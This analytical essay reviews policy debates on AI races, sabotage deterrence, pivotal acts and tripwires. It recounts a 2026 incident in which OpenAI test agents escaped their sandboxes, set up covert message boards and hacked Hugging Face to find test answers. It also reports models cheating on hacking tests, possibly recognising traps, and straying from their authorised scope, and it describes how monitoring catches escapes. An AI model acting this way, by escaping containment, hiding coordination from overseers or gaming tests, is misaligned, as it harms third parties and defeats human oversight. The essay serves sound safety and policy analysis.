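A threat deters nobody if the rival thinks it is a bluff. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, so the United States might ignore another. China might in fact hold back, either because it feared retaliation or because it expected to catch up. Delaney and Peter Wildeford argued in an earlier critique that the two countries are probably only months apart in AI, which makes a decisive lead less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that fully automated its research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

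Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the suggestion that governments may lack the foresight to act. Intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing ways to disrupt it. What governments consider acceptable can also change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage is self-defence against a coercive bid for total dominance.

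These replies are most convincing for the lower rungs of the ladder. States hack each other all the time, so a cyberattack on an AI project would surprise nobody, but it is also the kind of attack a well-run project is most likely to survive. Missiles would do more damage, but a threat by one nuclear power to bomb another's data centres is much harder to believe. Iran did hit Amazon data centres with missiles in March 2026, as TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* mentions, but those data centres were in the Gulf, and Iran was already in a conflict with the United States. MAIM would require a state to consider such an attack in peacetime, on the home territory of a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

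Mueller has since helped develop an alternative. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI systems and the infrastructure around them more resilient, whereas MAIM works only if they stay vulnerable.

### The Stokes report

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, brought the idea of attacking data centres to a wider public, though Stokes does not defend MAIM in it. He supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what the United States and China would do at each stage, from when both are pursuing it to when both have it. He warns that the stages might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it. He also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides those in Silicon Valley.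 If he is right, an American government could mistake ordinary Chinese progress for a bid for dominance, which is the kind of error Arnold fears.

Besides the exercise on when and how to intervene, Stokes's published recommendations are for Washington to track the inputs to AGI and to put the subject on the agenda of talks with China. He discusses force in the body of the report, where he writes that a country that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He puts missiles and bombs last. At an online event the following week, he went a little further and said that American agencies should begin to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

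Press coverage made Stokes sound more eager than he was. According to TechRadar's headline, he told the United States to bomb Chinese data centres, and Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the idea as a plan to "flatten the competition". Both articles also said he treats AGI as inevitable, but he explicitly makes no judgement about whether it will arrive.

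China's state-run Global Times responded with a hostile editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers*, which called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and declared that China would not let the plan succeed. A state newspaper would probably say this whatever Beijing privately intended, so the editorial is weak evidence of what China would do under threat. But it does suggest that attitudes have not yet changed much in the way Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

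TechRadar asked whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. Under MAIM it could be, if the United States were making a bid for dominance, because the threat of sabotage has to apply to both countries. None of Stokes's published recommendations is for Washington to accept this. Stokes does recommend preparing to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which would give the United States AGI without taking it away from China.

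## The case for building powerful AI first

Stokes advises a country that comes second in building AGI to copy or steal it. Many people in the American government and the AI industry want to build it first. They argue that somebody will build dangerous AI regardless, so the world is safest if the most careful or most democratic developer does so before the others. This is an unusual kind of preemptive action because it adds a project instead of stopping one. Strictly speaking, it is prevention, since the rival system it is meant to forestall does not exist yet.

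In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the argument for racing but set out the four assumptions behind it: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage; a country's security depends on who that is; and some rival is already racing or soon will be. Anyone who doubts one of these assumptions has much less reason to race.

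### Aschenbrenner's early statement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his online series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists that could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, and that a few months might be enough if there were a rapid intelligence explosion.

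Aschenbrenner expects China to compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could never be overthrown, because robot soldiers and police would not rebel.

He also thinks a lead would make development safer. Developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they could control their systems. He thinks a country whose rival was two months behind would not dare to stop, but a country with a two-year lead could. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by breaking it. He wants the United States to use its lead to impose safety rules on everyone else. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries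 received help with peaceful nuclear technology and American military power backed the bargain.

This plan needs a bigger lead than the United States seems to have. If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, as MIRI's team estimated, one such delay would use up the lead. Theft could end the lead sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally rate AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three out of five, and only level five keeps out a determined major power.

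### American policy

The US government has adopted the goal of winning the AI race more readily than the plan to use the lead to work on safety. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has since declared that whoever wins AI wins, and they find that his administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also point out that it has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if the race will decide the future of the world.

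A country can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) thought that most American politicians wanted only the general lead. The chip sales suggest this is still partly true, although politicians now talk about a race.

### Why safety-minded companies work at the frontier

Some of the people building the most capable models also warn that such models could be catastrophic. One reason they build them anyway is close to Aschenbrenner's. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority".

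Supporters of building first also argue that safety research needs powerful models. Methods of controlling weak models may not work on strong ones, so alignment researchers want strong models to study and perhaps to help with the research. In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, though it disbanded the team responsible the following year. If safety research depends on frontier models, a general slowdown would delay it too, and a careful company that stayed behind the frontier would learn less about the most dangerous systems.

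Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that frontier models may help safety research but deny that this is a reason to race. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop when a model fails. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Their argument seems right, so the research argument supports working at the frontier much better than it supports moving the frontier quickly. Amodei's more recent proposal for a delay between generations fits that view.

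### The pivotal act

Building powerful AI first does not stop others from building it later. Aschenbrenner would have the first developer enforce rules, but Yudkowsky argued for a much more drastic requirement in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He wrote that whoever first controlled a powerful AI would need to perform a pivotal act, a single action that permanently stops others from building dangerous AI. Being careful would not be enough, because a careless developer would soon follow. Chips are everywhere and algorithms spread, so he expected several more developers to be able to destroy the world within about two years of the first.

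Yudkowsky's usual example was an AI that destroyed every GPU in the world. He did not recommend this, but used it to show roughly how powerful the act would have to be. He thought an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone else, and that if some modest action were enough, people could take it today without waiting for AI. The winner would therefore have to control a system that could kill everyone if its goals were slightly wrong. Yudkowsky expected the attempt to fail, so his argument was more a reason for despair than a reason to race.

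The idea had circulated around MIRI for years, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch had criticised it that April, two months before Yudkowsky's essay. Critch objected to the intention as well as the act. If a company plans to shut down everyone else's AI by force, its rivals and its own government have good reason to fear it, and they may race against it or try to stop it. The plan would also damage the company from within, because it would need staff willing to impose their will on the rest of the world, and they would have trouble trusting each other. In a second essay that June, Critch proposed a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions each do part of the work. For example, AI companies could produce convincing evidence of a danger, and governments could then pass laws against it.

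Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied to Critch with a gentler version of the act. A developer could use AI to create fast digital copies of human researchers, who would watch for dangerous projects and intervene only where necessary. This would avoid mass destruction, but other countries would still have to trust whoever ran the copies. The treaty Yudkowsky now wants is closer to Critch's process than to burning GPUs, although it still relies on force. The choice between an act and a process depends largely on time. If a second dangerous system would follow the first within months, a process involving many governments could easily be too slow.

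### Do the reasons for racing defeat it?

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premises of the case for racing to build superintelligence, but argue that these premises make the race self-defeating. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival.

A rival that believed this might attack the leader before the project was finished. The rival would have no reason to attack if it did not understand the stakes, but then the leader would have nobody to race against. The leader would also be safe if it could hide the project, which is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and leave no margin for safety.

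The premises also make loss of control more likely. A decisive advantage requires the ability to defeat a rival's AI as well as its army, even if that AI is only slightly behind. This is much easier to imagine if capabilities improve extremely fast near the level of superintelligence, but that speed would also leave the least time to improve methods of controlling a system that could defeat any army, including its owner's.

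Winning the race would also be dangerous for the United States, because the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies. A race would encourage them to work quickly and in secret, so a victory sought in the name of democracy could end democracy in the United States.

A racer could answer part of this argument by saying that AI will improve gradually, but then rivals could probably keep up and coming first would matter less. The argument is weaker against someone who admits that racing is terrible but thinks losing would be worse. Katzke and Futerman give an example themselves. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, with results just as bad for the United States. A government that cared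 only about national survival would build it.

### When racing is the best reply

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from the other. People who favor racing usually see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. In a 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon show that the same simple model can produce either dilemma.

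Two countries each choose, once and at the same time, between careful and accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, each loses *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe.

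Suppose, purely for illustration, that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Added risk | Its own choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (*c* = 10) | Careful | 60 | 30 |
| Small (*c* = 10) | Accelerated | 70 | 50 |
| Large (*c* = 30) | Careful | 60 | 10 |
| Large (*c* = 30) | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

The 70, for instance, is a 75% chance of 100 plus a 25% chance of 20, minus 10. When the risk is small, accelerating is better whether the rival is careful or accelerates, so both countries accelerate and get 50, though they would have got 60 by both being careful. When the risk is large, a country should be careful if its rival is careful and accelerate if its rival accelerates. The best strategy changes when *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 20 in this example.

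With these numbers, being careful is the better choice if the chance that the rival is also careful is more than 20/*c*. That threshold is about 67% when *c* is 30 and 20% when *c* is 100. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that even far from perfect inspections could be good enough, as long as both governments think the danger is very large.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but the two may disagree. If Washington thought *c* was 10 while Beijing thought it was 30, Washington would accelerate in any case, and Beijing would accelerate too if it expected this.

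The model also favours racing because the cost, *c*, is the same whether one country races or both do. Accelerating is therefore the best reply to a rival who accelerates, however large *c* is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger. If it raised *c* from 30 to 55, a country that joined the race would expect 5, while one that stayed careful would still expect 10. Restraint would then be the better choice even against a rival certain to race.

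In another version of the model, the countries develop AI over many rounds and earn money from ordinary progress until AGI arrives, which could happen in any round. Suppose again that the risk is small, and that each country must choose one policy in advance. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint can last as long as careful development earns about 1.1 more per round than racing alone would. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn 10 more per round. In this case restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early.

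### The three risks in the October 2026 paper

Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warn that the United States could lose a race it had started. At most one country can win, and if the United States treats AI as a race, it may lead China to try harder.

The second risk is war. A country that was falling behind might attack the country in the lead, or let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision. AI may also make it hard to tell which country is stronger, so two countries could go to war because both expect to win.

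Losing control of AI is the third risk and, in their view, could be by far the worst. Developers can build AGI faster if they ignore safety, so the least careful may finish first. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.

Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan depends on too much going well. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable harm. The United States would also have to care about safety once it had won.

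They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as concluding that Americans have created and spread nearly all of the story of such a race, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that Aschenbrenner's account helps bring about the dangerous world it describes. However, the evidence about China comes mostly from public sources, and a secret programme might leave little trace in speeches or published budgets.

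The paper recommends that countries share what they learn about alignment even if they cannot agree on anything else. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Even a country committed to building superintelligence first could accept this advice, since nobody gains if a rival loses control of one.

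### Would restraint hand over the lead?

Supporters of racing answer that if one side holds back, it only gives the other the lead. In the RAND model, a careful country facing a reckless one does get the worst result in the table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and that each country's choice affects the other's. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race.

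The example with the 10% and 20% risks treats both numbers as fixed. If the rush to build first raised America's own risk of losing control to 25%, or if an agreement with inspections cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, restraint would be safer.

The racers' answer is therefore a good objection to stopping alone, but a weaker objection to offering to stop if the other side also stops and allows inspections. Aschenbrenner would reply that a country could break such an agreement and race ahead too quickly for anyone to respond. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres that other countries could see, though they concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. If that happened, a country that had held back might not find out in time that its rival was racing. A country that had raced would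 have trouble too, because it could not tell how large its lead was or how long it could slow down without being overtaken.

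## The case for acting only when agreed warning signs appear

Supporters of tripwires would put off the choice between halting AI development and racing to be first. They want governments and companies to write down in advance which observations would justify drastic action and what that action would be, and to let development continue until someone makes one of those observations. They also want the means of stopping to exist beforehand, because a government that has to work out how to shut down data centres during an emergency will probably be too slow.

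People can agree on which warning sign should trigger action even if they disagree about the danger. Someone who is sure that AI will never break out of a secure test environment should see little downside in promising to stop if it does. A public promise also makes it harder to explain the sign away if it appears.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will put certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for such commitments. A model is "High" if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could open up new ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, even if it never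 plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

These triggers are fairly precise, but the required response is vague, because the safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A group of senior staff advises on whether they do, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. Those who judge whether the company has to stop therefore have the most to lose from stopping.

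### The off switch

Barnett and Scher apply the same idea to the whole world. Most governments do not yet want the halt that Barnett and Scher favour, so the two first ask for the ability to carry one out. This "off switch" would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a group of states, to stop dangerous AI development and use everywhere.

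Governments would need to know where large collections of chips were, who could order a shutdown and how the order would be passed down. They would also need more than one way to cut off a data centre, in case the first failed. The shutdown system could have several levels, so that a government could stop one kind of activity without stopping everything. The first version might cover only the United States.

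Barnett and Scher describe a staged halt. After an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control, governments would first deal with the immediate threat. They would then pause dangerous development for months or years while they prepared a longer moratorium. If the United States had a large enough lead, it could begin alone and use the time to negotiate with others, who would see that it was accepting a disadvantage to be cautious.

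The hardest question is when to halt AI development. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that false alarms could be harmful, but they believe humanity loses if it halts too late. They do not settle how many false alarms would be acceptable. One threshold they suggest is that governments should stop a model from spreading if its release would make a later halt impossible.

An off switch is less of a compromise than it sounds, because it would require much of the chip tracking in MIRI's draft agreement even if governments never ordered a halt. Anyone who fears that officials would abuse that tracking has nearly as much reason to oppose the switch as to oppose a halt. Barnett and Scher answer that a jointly controlled switch is less likely to lead to tyranny than a halt that one country imposes after winning the race. They are probably right, but this will not reassure people who oppose both.

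### The attack on Hugging Face

Events at OpenAI in 2026 tested whether a company would notice a warning sign and act on it. That spring the company was training several experimental models as agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it in a software store that many sandboxes shared. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both problems at about that time, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

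On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, which they traced to a test of how well models can break into software. OpenAI later disclosed in a technical report that the staff on call had advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared store, OpenAI took the store offline and closed the gaps it had found. The managers in charge of the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had regained internet access and started another message board.

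Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not notice its agents' suspicious activity until 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told that they no longer worked.

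OpenAI's staff had therefore seen a warning sign more than six weeks before the attack. The company now accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent analysis of the attack, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period left out the weeks when OpenAI's staff saw the signs and let the agents continue.

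### Which responses OpenAI had planned

OpenAI took several drastic steps over the following months. It had fixed only some of them in advance.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Had it fixed the response in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research systems | Mostly not. It had an incident plan, but afterwards added clearer rules on who could stop a run |
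| July to August | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer | Mostly not. It worked out many of the conditions for restarting during the pause |
| 7 August | Tightened security around Astra, its next major model, and slowed its development | Yes, under the Preparedness Framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | No. The run had to meet requirements that OpenAI had written that summer |
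| September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Partly. It had a rule for pausing an activity after a serious alert, but this pause was much wider |
| Autumn | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version | Partly. It now requires a safety review before each stage, but still judges most of the results itself |

The Astra decision is the best evidence that if-then commitments can work. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI slowed a valuable product more than three weeks before it was sure, because of a rule it had written before Astra existed.

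The pauses in training depended much more on judgement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes them to the July attack, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if it felt that "capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Because that promise depends on what the company feels, nobody outside it can tell when the promise applies, so it is not a tripwire.

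A company can also change its own rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models are reaching the framework's thresholds. Most of the changes announced so far make the rules stricter, but OpenAI could loosen a rule just as easily. There is also some doubt about who applies the framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team remains.

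In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, a position close to the argument for building first.

Yet in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic thus slowed down without a warning sign, even though it had withdrawn its promise to pause. That is some evidence of caution, but the public cannot rely on it as it could on an enforceable rule.

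### From company promises to common rules

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees and that democratic governments work with industry to control the pace of AI. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

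The US government has adopted the least demanding parts. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, recommends steps similar to the first, and the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But President Trump has argued that regulation should be lighter because China might catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

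In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes turning if-then commitments into law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. If its abilities passed a set limit and its safeguards had not kept up, the authorities could block its training or use. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what observation would convince him.

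Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Gupta writes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that the debate is likely to resume when a new Congress meets in January.

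OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggest a series of capability thresholds, with developers required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They complain that OpenAI paused in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. This is a strong argument for common thresholds, because a company is much more likely to keep a promise to stop if its rivals have to stop at the same point.

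The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that consistently gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while a model that consistently gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

Perplexity would be an unreliable warning sign, despite the advantage of being a single number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without approaching the limit. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI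 would use other tests alongside perplexity, but it has not said who would enforce the thresholds.

### Late, missed and misread warnings

Tests may reveal a danger only after it has begun. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, gives several reasons:

- Some dangerous abilities may appear only after release, when users give a model new tools or train it further. Researchers have removed a model's safety training for as little as $200.
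- A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do.
- A company can test a model only once the model exists, and by then someone could steal it or release it by accident.

The Hugging Face attack is a more direct example of the last problem. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test what its models could really do, and the attack happened during the test. A rule that required OpenAI to stop when a test revealed a dangerous ability would have taken effect too late to protect Hugging Face.

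Reassuring results are also hard to interpret. After the attack, OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests without its usual safeguards. Astra never tried, which could mean either that it was well behaved or that it recognised the trap. OpenAI also could not assume that the improvement would last. In September Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

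People may draw the wrong lesson from even a clear warning sign. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any disaster people survived would almost certainly come from a system much weaker than superintelligence, so companies could blame something other than the race to build superintelligence. For example, if terrorists used AI to start a pandemic, developers might say they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one.

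Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to COVID-19. Experts could not rule out that the pandemic had begun with a laboratory leak, yet governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. The United States did react forcefully to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but partly by invading Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some officials had already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a shock mainly helps people who have a plan ready. That is a good reason to build an off switch before a disaster rather than wait passively for one.

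OpenAI responded to the July attack better than Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted. It called the attack a "warning shot", investigated the causes in detail and accepted expensive delays. But it restarted its largest training run less than seven weeks after the attack. It also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Relying on models this way may well be necessary, but it resembles the response Yudkowsky and Soares feared, which was to address dangerous AI by building more capable AI.

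### Setting tripwires conservatively

Supporters can reply that tripwires should be set well short of the danger, and that developers should stop when in doubt. OpenAI did this with Astra when it acted on a possibility. It has since adopted a similar rule for its monitoring system, which alerts staff to suspicious model behaviour. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the people on call seem to have needed a reason to stop the agents.

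When OpenAI replayed the July attack, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This test was somewhat easy because OpenAI had already studied the attack. A breach in September is better evidence. A model in training found a new way to reach the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which seems modest.

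Agreed warning signs will be less useful if models become better at hiding their intentions. OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor, so it wants the first shared threshold to depend on whether developers can still monitor them reliably. This is sensible because developers would have to stop once they could no longer reliably detect danger, rather than wait for it to appear.

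A false alarm matters little if the response is to pause one training run for an afternoon, but it could be disastrous if a government responds by closing every large data centre in its territory or attacking a rival's. The most forceful interventions therefore need better evidence, which may arrive later than the evidence for a pause. Setting every threshold earlier would not solve this problem, because a threshold as cautious as the compute limit in MIRI's draft agreement, for example, would amount to a halt.

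Tripwires are an alternative to a halt only if people have enough time to act between the first clear sign and the point at which nobody can stop the system. OpenAI's staff had more than six weeks in the summer of 2026 and did not use that time. A faster and more secretive system might leave much less time.

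## The case for restraint and resilience instead of early intervention

Supporters of tripwires are prepared to take drastic action once a warning sign appears, but advocates of restraint and resilience want governments to rely on such action as little as possible. Some of them doubt that AI will become dangerous suddenly. Others accept a high risk of catastrophe but think a long delay would cause even more deaths.

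### Adapting as AI spreads

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. A laboratory may improve a model within months, but companies have to turn it into useful products, and their customers have to change the way they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised production around the motors, which took decades.

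Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the danger depends mainly on deployment, meaning what people let AI systems do. Hospitals and power companies have their own reasons to be slow to hand over decisions that could kill people, and regulators can require them to go slowly. Much of the protection against misuse also lies outside the model. If a fraudster asks for a friendly email to a customer, nothing in the request shows that the customer is a victim, but an email filter or a bank's security checks may still stop the fraud.

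Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands, for example by licensing developers or banning the release of open models. They object that nonproliferation would give a few companies or governments a great deal of power and leave everyone else dependent on the same few systems, so that one flaw could affect them all. They add that a single leak could undo it. They would rather have governments improve defences and learn more about how AI causes harm. Most of this work would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about AI, whereas a halt would be largely wasted if they are right.

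The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for the essay's argument. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so the slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks did nothing to prevent it. AI also seems to spread fastest inside the companies that make it, where METR found it speeding up research. A defender of the essay could reply that OpenAI had in effect deployed its agents when it gave them tools and a poorly sealed network, and that many of the fixes were ordinary computer security. The attack also supports the case for resilience in one respect, because Hugging Face disclosed it three days before OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on its own side.

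In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by RAND, Jackson (2026) plans for a world in which AI accidents are normal. The paper presents resilience as a competitive advantage as well as a matter of safety. A country that recovers quickly from accidents keeps more of the benefits of AI, and Jackson argues that even a modest advantage of this kind could grow into a decisive one.

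Resilience helps only against harm that people can survive. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody could correct the first failure will see better email filters and disaster planning as irrelevant.

### Promising not to attack

Even if AI spreads slowly, a government may panic about a rival's progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes roughly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

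Mazarr does not expect promises to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He also wants the United States to improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never falls far behind, and protect its data centres by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. Most important, he wants the country to prepare the whole of society for disruption, with much stronger cybersecurity and practice at running essential services when some systems are down. He thinks nuclear peace during the Cold War rested on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack, and he wants to create similar confidence about AI.

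Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country faces a single moment when it must attack or accept defeat. He expected the first serious dangers to be separate incidents, some hostile and others caused by loss of control. The Hugging Face attack fits that description fairly well, since it did real damage without bringing any country closer to dominance. But he concedes that leaders might act differently if one profound threshold appeared. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) leaves open whether an early lead in AGI would fade or reinforce itself.

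Parts of the plan also conflict. If the United States hid and scattered its data centres, China would find it harder to tell whether American progress was gradual. In the simplest version of Root's model, both countries choose sabotage, so neither would keep a promise that nothing enforced. Root also models repeated dealings between the two countries, where a promise could be more credible because breaking it would have consequences later.

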